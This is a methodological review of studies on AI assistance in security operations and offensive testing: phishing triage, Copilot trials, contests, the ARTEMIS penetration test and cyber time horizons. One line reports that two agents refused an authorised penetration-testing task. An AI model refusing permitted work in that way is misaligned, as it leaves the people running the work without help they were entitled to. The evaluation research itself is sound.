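A SOC analyst mostly works through a queue of cases that software has built. An AI agent can therefore help either by making each case easier to judge or by removing cases from the queue. Microsoft has tested an agent that does both, and most of the measured gain came from removing cases.

### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company. About a quarter had less than a year's experience, and about a third had more than three years.

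The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them (11.8%) malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, although on larger samples Microsoft has measured its precision and recall at about 80%. To test how analysts react to the agent's mistakes, Bono therefore had to introduce errors himself. To create a missed threat, for example, he labelled a malicious email "not malicious" and attached an explanation written for a harmless one.

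Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent's verdicts caught four of the five, missed the other, and wrongly flagged one harmless email. Bono randomly assigned analysts to three groups:

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What analysts saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | The emails only |
| Blind | 59 | The five flagged emails first | The emails only, with no mention of AI |
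| Aware | 56 | The five flagged emails first | The emails, with the agent's verdicts and short explanations |

Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correct answer on a malicious email earned four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

Bono removed 13 responses that scored below 40%. Removing people because of their results can bias a trial, but these were few and came from all three groups, and Bono reports that removing them didn't change the overall conclusions.

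### Effects on speed, accuracy and attention

In normal use, the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the ones it flags. In the trial, analysts judged all 25 emails. For the main results, Bono used those judgements to calculate what would have happened if analysts had seen only the flagged emails.

By this calculation, which assumes the agent makes no mistakes, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If the agent's precision and recall are 80%, the ratio is 5.0, which is probably closer to what Microsoft would see on its own email. If 20% of the emails are malicious instead of 11.8%, the ratio falls to 3.1. All these gains are significant at the 99% level.

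Bono also reports a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Precision was 42% in the control group and 88% among analysts working with the imperfect agent. Equal weighting is a strange choice because the trial's pay scheme treated threats as four times as important.

The paper gives p-values but shows intervals only as a shaded band on a chart, so the approximate 95% intervals below are calculated from the p-values.

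| Outcome | Control | Aware | Effect, in percentage points | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, if the agent makes no mistakes | 79% | 88% | +13 | 0 to +26 |
| Recall, if the agent's own recall is 80% | 79% | 70% | −4 | −16 to +8 |
| Correctly flagged threats that analysts confirmed | 82% | 88% | +6 | −7 to +19 |
| Wrongly flagged emails that analysts called malicious | 48% | 54% | +6 | −15 to +27 |
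| Harmless emails, cleared by the agent, that analysts also cleared | 65% | 86% | +21 | +5 to +37 |
| Threats, cleared by the agent, that analysts missed | 17% | 46% | +29 | +12 to +46 |

In the two recall rows, the effect differs from the raw difference between the groups because Bono adjusted for experience. The adjustment is puzzlingly large. Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than others, and made up 31% of the control group but only 20% of the Aware group. That imbalance should change the result by about one point, but the adjustment reduces the loss of recall from nine points to four.

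One of the trial's research questions was whether recall would stay close to the manual result, such as within three points either way. The interval for the change in recall includes a loss of 16 points, so the trial can't rule out a serious loss. Bono still concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs", because the loss of recall wasn't statistically significant.

Analysts in the Aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the control group (2.8 minutes against 1.9, p = 0.006). They spent less time on each harmless one (1.8 minutes against 2.4) and less time in total (50.5 minutes against 56.9), but neither difference was significant. (The paper labels the times per email as seconds, but they match the totals only as minutes.) Bono interprets these results as analysts moving their attention to the real threats. However, the Aware group met four of its five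 malicious emails at the start, while still getting used to the task, and the control group met them throughout the queue. If everyone is slow at the start, the Aware group would seem to give threats more attention even if it ignored the agent. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so comparing it with the Aware group would show whether the verdicts changed how analysts divided their attention, but the paper compares the Aware group only with the control group.

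Bono also concludes that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, but the intervals are too wide to be sure. The evidence is much clearer that "not malicious" verdicts swayed analysts, since those who saw the agent wrongly clear a threat were more than twice as likely to miss it. Real mistakes might be even harder to catch, because an email that fools the agent may also fool people, whereas Bono's invented mistakes used ordinary malicious emails.

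### When an agent chooses the cases

When an AI agent closes some cases itself, the mix of cases left for the analyst changes, so her average times per case before and after the agent's introduction measure different work. Suppose a queue has 80 simple alerts that take two minutes each and 20 complex ones that take 20 minutes each, for an average of 5.6 minutes. If an agent closes the simple alerts and helps the analyst finish each complex one in 15 minutes, her average time per case nearly triples, even though her total time falls from 560 minutes to 300.

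AI assistance may also give analysts more to read for each case. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes 32 interviews in which security professionals reported handling fewer cases, each with dense explanations, confidence scores and evidence to check.

Output per hour can rise even if the analyst works exactly as before. In Bono's sample, 11 of the 93 emails were malicious. If an analyst sees only those 11, and catches the same share of threats at the same speed per email, they will find about 8.5 times as many per hour. Using the Blind group, Bono estimated that removing emails from the queue accounted for 78% to 87% of the productivity gain, depending on the scenario, and that seeing the verdicts and explanations accounted for the rest.

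Bono's formula for productivity with the agent is, in words:

> threats found per minute = agent's precision × share of flagged threats that the analyst confirms ÷ average minutes per flagged email

The formula doesn't include the agent's recall, so an agent that flagged only the 20 most obvious threats out of 200 could score very well even though the other 180 would reach employees' inboxes.

The next table scales the trial's 25-email queue up to 1,000 emails, 200 of them malicious, using the published rates and times for the imperfect agent.

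| | Analyst hours | Threats found | Threats missed | False alarms | Threats found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 38 | 158 | 42 | 285 | 4.2 |
| Agent closes the emails it clears | 11 | 141 | 59 | 22 | 12.8 |
| Agent gives verdicts, but analysts read everything | 34 | 162 | 38 | 128 | 4.8 |

Letting the agent close emails triples the output per hour, saves 27 hours and prevents most false alarms, but 17 more threats get through. Bono's adjustment for experience reduces that to about eight more, with an interval from roughly 32 more to 16 fewer. A company with no time to read reported emails would still gain a lot from the agent, while a bank that already reads every one might prefer to keep doing so.

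Bono argues that there is little point in having analysts check the emails the agent clears, because they tend to agree with it. In this example, though, analysts who check them find 21 more threats in 23 hours. Whether finding an extra threat is worth about an hour of an analyst's time depends on how much damage a successful phishing email could do, which the trial didn't measure.

Researchers can avoid both problems by giving each group the same original queue and measuring total time and all errors, including threats in cases the agent closed. A company already using such an agent could ask analysts who can't see its verdicts to check a random sample of closed emails.

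### The earlier Security Copilot trials

Microsoft had already run two trials of Security Copilot, a chat-style assistant built into its security software. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals over the following winter. Participants worked on two staged attacks in a practice copy of Microsoft's Defender software. One attack involved ransomware, and the other was a financial fraud using a stolen mailbox. Half the participants had Copilot, and all of them answered questions about scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

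| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without Copilot (out of 15) | 9.07 | 7.15 |
| Average score with Copilot (out of 15) | 9.74 | 9.67 |
| Estimated time saved overall | 23.1% | 25.9% |
| Estimated time saved on the response task | −26.3% (slower) | 19.2% (not significant) |
| Key facts in the summary without Copilot (out of 15) | 4.67 | 5.89 |
| Key facts in the summary with Copilot (out of 15) | 6.95 | 10.61 |

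The professionals' gain in accuracy was small but statistically significant (p = 0.04). They were slower on the response task, which Edelman and colleagues attribute to Copilot's loading time. It often exceeded 20 seconds, which matters on a very short task.

The time savings are estimates of how long people without Copilot would have needed to match the accuracy of those with it. These estimates assume that more time would have led people to the right answers, which is questionable for novices, many of whom apparently gave up and guessed. The measured gap in finishing time was only about five minutes, although novices with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes.

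The summary scores are even harder to interpret. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and the language model that graded the summaries counted key facts but did not check for false claims. Novices also included more key facts than professionals, with or without Copilot, so the score probably depends more on length than on expertise.

The trial may also have favoured Copilot because the professionals didn't have their usual tools. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this and say the tasks matched Copilot's abilities more closely than real work would. The trials are useful evidence about a 2023 assistant compared with Defender alone, but a SOC choosing a tool today needs a different comparison.

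Microsoft later ran a similar trial with people who manage company accounts and devices. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports that participants using Copilot were 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time.

### What records from live operations can identify

Trials on practice incidents don't establish whether a tool helps in a working SOC. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) used records of 95,522 incidents to compare 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't. In the third month after adoption, adopters' average time to resolve an incident was 30.13% lower than expected from the comparison group. The p-value was 0.0487, which implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to a reduction of half or more. There was no significant difference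 in the first two months. A delay is plausible if people need time to learn the tool, but a p-value so close to 0.05 in one month out of three is weak evidence of an effect.

Comparing changes across organisations can remove some sources of bias. Suppose the average time falls from ten hours to six at organisations that adopt the tool, and from ten to nine elsewhere. A before-and-after comparison of the adopters would put the tool's effect at four hours. Subtracting the one-hour improvement elsewhere lowers the estimate to three and removes the effect of anything that helped everyone equally, such as an update to Defender. It also removes permanent differences between organisations, such as one always having had a faster team.

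The study can't separate Copilot's effect from the effects of anything else that changed only at the companies that adopted it. A company that bought Copilot may also have hired a new SOC manager or bought other software in the same month. It may have bought Copilot because of an unusually bad quarter, after which its figures would probably have improved anyway. Analysts could also resolve incidents faster by investigating them less thoroughly. Bono and colleagues say that unobserved differences prevent them from identifying the cause, and describe the result as an association.

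A follow-up study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), looked for signs of lower quality by examining how often organisations reopened closed incidents, along with three other measures. Adoption was associated with 68% fewer reopenings, but without one of the study's data filters, the reduction shrinks to 19% and is no longer significant. Counting reopenings also misses any attack that nobody noticed after the analyst closed the case.

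### How analysts at eSentire used GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 during their normal work between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems. They had volunteered, and most were front-line staff who sort alerts. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company rules kept confidential data out of the questions.

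About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, typically what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code or search patterns. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency whose researchers analysed the data, reports that analysts asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of requests. Microsoft's phishing agent starts with that kind of answer, which these analysts seldom requested.

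Use was uneven. One analyst asked about 600 questions, while 34 of the 45 were light users. Even in the busiest month, only 25 used the model. If light users gained little from a similar tool, a trial that offered it to a whole SOC would measure a small effect of access, even if heavy users gained a lot.

The study doesn't estimate any effect on performance, because it had no comparison group and didn't measure speed or accuracy. Some later papers have overlooked this. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, cites the study as finding that language models reduced workload, which the study didn't measure. The study is most useful for designing trials. A realistic test of a chat assistant should have participants work with unfamiliar commands and write reports, as well as classify alerts.

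Two more recent studies also describe how people use AI or what they think of it, without measuring how much it improves their work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on researchers who worked as analysts in a SOC while introducing an AI agent there, and *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners.

### Controlled studies of incident investigation

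The largest recent study of security investigations, Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), compared how 148 people investigated two cloud security alerts with or without an agent from Dropzone AI. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study randomly assigned participants to the agent or to standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft. The alliance is an industry non-profit, and its announcement presents the report as joint work with Dropzone.

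| | With the agent | Without it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, storage alert | 97% | 68% | 45% |
| Correct conclusion, login alert | 85% | 63% | 61% |

These accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). Virtualization Review gives 86% and 81% for the group without the agent, which would make the benefit much smaller, but the table matches the 22-to-29-point advantage in the alliance's own summary. If the groups were equal in size, the margins of error would be about 11 and 14 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. But two alerts are too few to show how the agent would perform on a normal mix of real attacks and false alarms.

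The alliance also claims that the agent protects analysts from fatigue. From the first alert to the second, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% without the agent and 16% with it. But the alerts were different, so the second may have been harder to investigate fully without help. Giving half the participants the alerts in reverse order would separate the two explanations. Two alerts are also too few to represent a tiring shift.

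Google's study was much smaller, but its participants were more experienced. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 of the company's security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. In one experiment, 15 of them wrote summaries of past incidents, starting either from a blank page or from a draft by Gemini 1.5 Flash. They averaged 250 seconds with a draft and 310 without. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.208), and the 95% confidence interval implied by that p-value runs from about 150 seconds saved to 30 seconds lost.

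The drafts needed careful checking. In a separate comparison of AI and human summaries, analysts found factual errors in the AI version in 42% of cases and missing details in 35%. After analysts edited the drafts, two other analysts preferred the edited versions to human summaries in 116 comparisons and the human summaries in 17. However, those human summaries came from the original investigations in 2022 and 2023, when the writers didn't know their work would be judged in a study. The summaries that participants wrote from a blank page would have been a fairer comparison.

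### A feasible trial for threat hunters

No published randomised trial appears to have compared experienced threat hunters working with and without AI. The nearest work tests something else:

- Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, had AI agents hunt alone through recorded Windows logs. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. Newer models may do better, and even a weak hunter might help a person to write searches.
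- *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) had three analysts accept or reject models' answers, which measures the models.
- *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a 37% reduction in investigation time for a 2023 tool called HuntGPT, but notes the limited scale of the evaluation.
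- SentinelOne's *PinnacleOne ExecBrief* describes stage contests in which a volunteer using the company's AI beats an expert hunter without it. Nobody assigned the tool at random.

A proper trial is feasible because hunters can work on recordings. *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024), a study of how hunters think, observed professionals replaying past hunts, mostly in a commercial tool. Researchers can also produce new material in quantity. Chona and colleagues combined 106 recorded attack procedures into simulated campaigns of 75,000 to 135,000 log records, changing the times and names. Their recordings come from a public collection that AI models may have been trained on, so researchers running a trial should record their own attacks and hide them in logs of ordinary activity.

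Each hunter could search four logs for two hours each. The researchers would plant zero, one, two or three intrusions in each log, choosing the number at random. They would tell hunters that a log might be clean but not how many intrusions to expect, because someone who knows there are exactly two will stop after finding two. On average, a hunter would face six intrusions and one clean log.

The researchers would pair hunters who perform similarly on a short unaided hunt, then randomly give one member of each pair an AI agent. Both members of a pair would search the same four logs with their usual search software, which avoids the handicap in the Copilot trials. Different pairs should get different logs, so that the result doesn't depend on a few attacks. Each hunter should work either with the agent or without it, so that experience in one condition doesn't affect results in the other. The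 researchers should also run the agent alone on every log.

| Outcome | Scoring rule |
|---|---|
| Detection | An intrusion counts as found if the report names an affected machine or account and cites at least one planted event |
| Time | Minutes from opening the log to the first correct report of each intrusion, censored at two hours |
| False leads | Reports that experts reject without knowing who had AI, plus the minutes spent on them |

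Chona and colleagues scored individual malicious events, which suits an agent working alone. A human hunter who finds one event out of 200 may already have done enough, because the company can then investigate the machine. Detection should therefore be the main outcome, and the trial should set a limit on false leads in advance. Few SOCs would want an agent that raised detection from 40% to 60% if hunters using it also reported three nonexistent intruders in every clean log.

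To have an 80% chance of detecting that 20-point rise, a trial would need about 94 results per group if the results were independent. Each hunter supplies six on average, so if one person's results have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the trial needs about 31 hunters per group. If scores on the short unaided hunt have a correlation of 0.6 with the final scores, about 20 per group would be enough, the same number Yu and colleagues recruited for penetration testing. Paying 40 hunters $1,000 each for one day would cost $40,000. Preparing realistic logs and checking the reports would probably cost more.

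## Competitions and red-team comparisons without random assignment

A trial with 40 threat hunters is feasible, but some comparisons can't be made in a trial. The best hacking teams are unlikely to work without their tools just because they were randomly assigned to, and a university can't build 40 copies of its live network. Researchers who want to study such teams or networks usually have to do it at a hacking contest or during an authorised test of a real organisation.

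Contests also attract far more people than a researcher could hire. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, invited AI teams to compete in Hack The Box's annual contest Cyber Apocalypse, for which 8,129 human teams registered. Two AI teams entered a total of four agents. Anthropic enters its Claude models in public contests partly because the contests last several days and the opponents range from school teams to professional researchers.

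In these comparisons, everyone attempts the same challenges in the same period, so an easy challenge can't favour one side. But without random assignment, the people on the two sides may differ in ways that affect the results. A contest, like a red-team exercise, can therefore show what is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how much AI improves the average team.

### Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest

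The NeuroGrid competition ran for 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine fields. Some teams used AI agents under human supervision, and others entered as human-only. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (2026) compares the two groups, including only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

| | Teams with AI | Human-only teams |
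|---|---|---|
| Attempted at least one challenge | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one | 87 (about 73%) | 441 (46%) |
| Challenges solved, among teams that solved any | 27% | 16% |
| Best team | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The shares that solved at least one challenge differ by 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The company's headline figure is that teams with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human teams. It divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' on each challenge, then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of influence to challenges that few people solved. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, while 5% and 1% solve another, the ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. Yet the AI teams' average solve rate is only 2.1 times the human teams' (22.5% against 10.5%). Dividing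 the average solve rates in this way would give NeuroGrid an overall ratio of roughly 2.7.

The AI teams' advantage narrows from 3.2 times among all teams to 2.84 in the top 25%, 2.3 in the top 10% and 1.69 in the top 5%. Hack The Box concludes that AI makes elite teams faster but not much more capable. However, it ranked teams by their contest results, which AI may have changed, rather than by their prior skill. The largest possible advantage also shrinks as human teams do better. If 60% of the top human teams solve a challenge, the AI teams' rate can't be more than 1.67 times as high. The narrowing is therefore poor evidence that experts gain less from AI.

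The speed advantage grows instead, from 1.4 times among all teams to 4.1 times in the top 5%. But these times come only from teams that solved each challenge, and AI may affect which teams solve it.

Although Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison, teams chose whether to use AI. Those that did had to connect an agent to the contest's platform, which may have put off casual players. The company doesn't explain how it checked that human-only teams avoided AI, and secret use would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. The company also sells training, and its report advises employers to invest more in training.

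### How self-selection can produce the gap

Suppose AI makes no difference at all to a contest. Serious teams have a 90% chance of solving at least one challenge and casual teams have a 30% chance, with or without AI. These invented figures show what happens if serious teams are more likely to choose AI:

| | Teams with AI | Solved at least one | Human-only teams | Solved at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
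| Serious | 70 | 63 (90%) | 270 | 243 (90%) |
| Casual | 30 | 9 (30%) | 730 | 219 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 72 (72%) | 1,000 | 462 (46%) |

The AI teams lead by 26 points, the same gap as in NeuroGrid, even though the tool had no effect. They lead because 21% of serious teams chose AI, compared with 4% of casual teams. The lead would disappear among the top teams, since nearly all of them are serious, whether or not they used AI. Self-selection alone can therefore produce both a large overall lead and a lead that shrinks towards the top.

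In NeuroGrid, the lead of the teams with AI shrank but didn't disappear. AI may have helped the best teams, or the best teams with AI may have been stronger to begin with. The randomised experiment by Yu and colleagues makes it likely that AI helps to some extent, but the contest results can't show how much of the lead came from AI, and more entrants wouldn't change that.

An agent's percentile rank also depends on which teams are counted. The best agent in Cyber Apocalypse finished in the top 10% of all registered teams but only in the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge. Including teams that signed up but never played makes an agent's rank look better.

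### ARTEMIS and ten professional testers

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten professional testers $2,000 each to look for flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines, and asked each to work for at least ten hours. Jones identifies the network as Stanford's computer science network in a company blog post, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (2025).

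The researchers also ran six existing agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one model plans the attack and assigns tasks to other models, up to eight at once in these runs, and a separate module checks the findings. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models. The researchers counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work.

They scored each valid finding by its severity and difficulty:

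> score = severity points + difficulty of detection + difficulty of exploitation

The severity points ran from 8 for a critical flaw to 1 for an informational one, the same weights Yu and colleagues used. If someone confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding all of it. A critical flaw with a detection difficulty of 2 and an exploitation difficulty of 5 would earn 15 points if exploited and 9 if only confirmed.

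| Place | Participant | Submissions | Valid | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tester 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Tester 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Tester 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 5 | Tester 5 | 7 | 100% | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| 6 | Tester 3 | 7 | 100% | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
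| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three testers | 4–6 | 83–100% | 24–29 | 13.0–24.0 | 39.0–53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two testers | 3–4 | 75–100% | 13–18 | 8.4–12.4 | 25.4–26.4 |
| 14–15 | CyAgent, two models | 5–7 | 57–80% | 12–13 | 7.4–10.6 | 19.4–23.6 |

The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and one stalled while mapping the network.

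The scoring rule affects who wins more than it affects ARTEMIS's rank. If only severity had counted, Tester 4 would have won and the better version of ARTEMIS would still have come second. If only difficulty had counted, that version would have come third.

The agents made more false reports than the people. Across both versions of ARTEMIS, 15 of 22 submissions were valid (68%), compared with 69 of 71 from the testers (97%). In one case, ARTEMIS received a "200 OK" response and reported that a default password had worked. The login had failed and the server had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed.

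The GPT-5 version, which came seventh, cost about $18 an hour, which the study contrasts with $60 an hour for a professional. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The figures for both versions cover only model fees, not the time of the research team member who watched the agents throughout or the university IT staff member who monitored the network. Jones, whose employer sells AI security services, combines the second-placed version's result with the seventh-placed version's price in writing that agents can outperform seasoned professionals "at a fraction of the cost".

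None of the testers used ARTEMIS, so the ranking is relevant to replacing testers rather than assisting them. The testers' instructions didn't mention AI, so the study also lacks a clear human-only condition.

The errors suggest that a tester and an agent might help each other. Eight of the ten testers found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it worked from a command line. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the testers couldn't open in their browsers because its encryption was outdated. But a tester with an agent might also spend hours checking its false reports, so measuring the net effect would require a condition in which testers work with the agent.

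The ranking is uncertain because each version of ARTEMIS ran once and only ten testers took part. The researchers also designed a second version of the agent's software after comparing the agent's approach with Tester 2's. If that version was in the ranking, its developers had learned from a competitor's work on the same network. On a live network, repairing a flaw that one tester reports also removes it for the next. Researchers should either delay repairs until everyone has finished, which may be unsafe, or record when each repair happened.

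### The same models, with and without students

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 entrants, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. They could use a chat assistant running on Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers recorded 2,299 messages. The researchers also gave the same challenges to four agents, each running on the same three models. The study reports no group working without AI, so it can't estimate uplift, but it shows what the same models could do without the students.

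The best agent, a commercial product running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have earned second place. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95 in fees. Claude Code with the same model would have come third.

Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting often limited the human teams more than the models' reasoning did. Participants frequently pasted in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Those with more AI experience used recognised prompting techniques more often (66% versus 23%) and succeeded at more of their tasks (62% versus 27%). Stronger users also told the assistant what they had noticed, for example that a server seemed to delay its replies deliberately. Some weaker users submitted the same challenge repeatedly, which worked only 13% of the time.

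The evidence that prompting matters is persuasive, but it doesn't separate the effect of prompting from other differences. Experienced AI users may also have known more about security. The agents had the advantage of running their own commands and making up to three attempts at each challenge. Their software also mattered a great deal, since the four agents solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 challenges when using Sonnet 4.5. A limited chat interface could therefore have held the students back even with excellent prompts. Researchers could compare the effects of prompting and software by randomly giving some students prompting lessons and others a better agent.

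The best agent's developers later worked with it on the five challenges it had failed and solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the contest. However, the agent might have solved one of them with another attempt, or the developers might have solved one without the agent, and nobody tested either possibility.

### Using experts' times to measure difficulty

People can also provide a scale for measuring tasks. If professionals usually need three hours for a task, researchers can call it a three-hour task and find out how often a model completes work of that length. A common method fits a curve like this one:

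> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the experts' time, b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is three hours and b is 1, the model completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of three-hour tasks and 25% of nine-hour tasks.

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, applied this approach to hacking with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, two leading models of early 2026 had horizons of about three hours with two million tokens. With ten million tokens, one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

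A three-hour horizon describes a model working alone, so it doesn't mean that the model saves a professional three hours. Researchers planning an uplift trial can still use experts' times to help avoid floor and ceiling effects.

These times are noisy because even professionals differ greatly in speed. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of two, so that many experts take half or twice the typical time. One expert's time could then easily be off by a factor of four. Averaging four experts' times (on a logarithmic scale) reduces this to a factor of two. Ten people can't time many of the 291 tasks more than once, since timing each task just once takes about 29 tasks per person.

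The choice of experts also affects how long a task appears to take. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered people tasks that matched their skills. A specialist in attacking compiled programs will probably finish a task of that kind sooner than a general penetration tester. Leaving out experts who give up on a hard task also makes the task look shorter than it is.

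Contest records provide more times, but often only for the winners. *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), an earlier study by Lyptus's founder, estimated how long some contest challenges would take mainly from the times of the first teams to solve others. Peters later acknowledged in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that the estimates also relied heavily on help from AI. Peters accepts that using the fastest times may have made the models' horizons too short. The bias can be large. If the typical team needs three hours and speeds vary as in the example above, the fastest of 100 teams will finish in about half an hour.

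If every expert time is double what it should be, the model's horizon is also doubled, but the horizon's doubling time is unaffected. At the growth rate Lyptus estimates, this error would make models look 5.7 months more advanced than they are. The doubling time is also wrong if the errors are proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is likely when experts finish few of the long tasks.

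Even perfectly measured human completion times would predict a model's success only roughly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, about 92% of agents solved a logic challenge that 44% of human teams solved, but people did better at reverse engineering.

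### Partial remedies

An organiser who can't assign AI at random can match teams on past scores. In the invented contest, comparing serious teams only with each other, and casual teams likewise, would remove the whole false gap. But past scores measure seriousness imperfectly. If they misclassify a fifth of each type of team, matching reduces the gap only from 26 points to 18. Matching also doesn't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how much free time a team has that weekend.

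Comparing a team with its own record removes stable differences in skill. If a team usually finishes around the middle and jumps to the top 10% after adopting an agent, its long-standing ability can't explain the jump, but a new member or more practice could. If most rivals adopt agents too, a team's rank may not change even though the agent helps. Counting the challenges solved avoids this problem, but a new contest may be harder or easier than the last. Practice can also affect experiments with a fixed order of conditions, as when Wan and colleagues gave everyone the AI in the second hour.

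Employers have a better option, a staged rollout, in which some offices get the tool before others. These invented figures show the average number of valid findings per tester, with an asterisk for months when the office had an agent:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 6 | 9* | 10* |
| Office B | 6 | 7 | 10* |
| Office C | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Office A's findings rise by three when it gets the agent, but findings at the waiting offices also rise by one, so the estimated effect is two. Comparing Office B with Office C in month 3 gives the same answer. Comparing B with A can mislead, because A's testers may still be learning to use the agent. If A's findings had risen from 9 to 12 in month 3, both offices would have gained three and the agent would seem to have no effect. The comparison should therefore use offices that are still waiting.

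If managers choose the order in which offices get the AI assistant, they may start with the most enthusiastic office. Several months of earlier records can show whether the offices were already improving at different rates. Choosing the order at random is better, but it requires enough offices. With three offices there are only six possible orders, so even a perfect result has a one-in-six chance of arising by luck.

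When none of this is possible, a sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. For a ratio R between two success rates, one common measure is:

> required strength = R + √(R × (R − 1))

In NeuroGrid, teams with AI were 1.58 times as likely to solve at least one challenge. A hidden trait could explain the whole gap if it was about 2.5 times as common among AI teams and made any team about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. If one of these figures is lower, the other must be higher. Seriousness in the invented contest could explain a gap this large, since it was 2.6 times as common among AI teams and tripled the chance of success. Differences of that size are quite plausible when one side has to set up an agent before it can play.

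Contest organisers could also offer AI to randomly chosen teams and let every team decide whether to use it. Suppose they give 500 of 1,000 teams free access to an agent, and 60% of those teams use AI, compared with 20% of the others. If 54% of the first group and 46% of the second solve at least one challenge, the offer raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. Since the offer raised AI use by 40 points, the estimated gain for teams that used AI only because of the offer is 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 points. This assumes that the offer affected results only through AI use. Dividing by 0.4 also widens the margin of error from about 6 points to 15, so even 1,000 teams would give only a rough estimate.

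## Separating the tool's contribution from the person's

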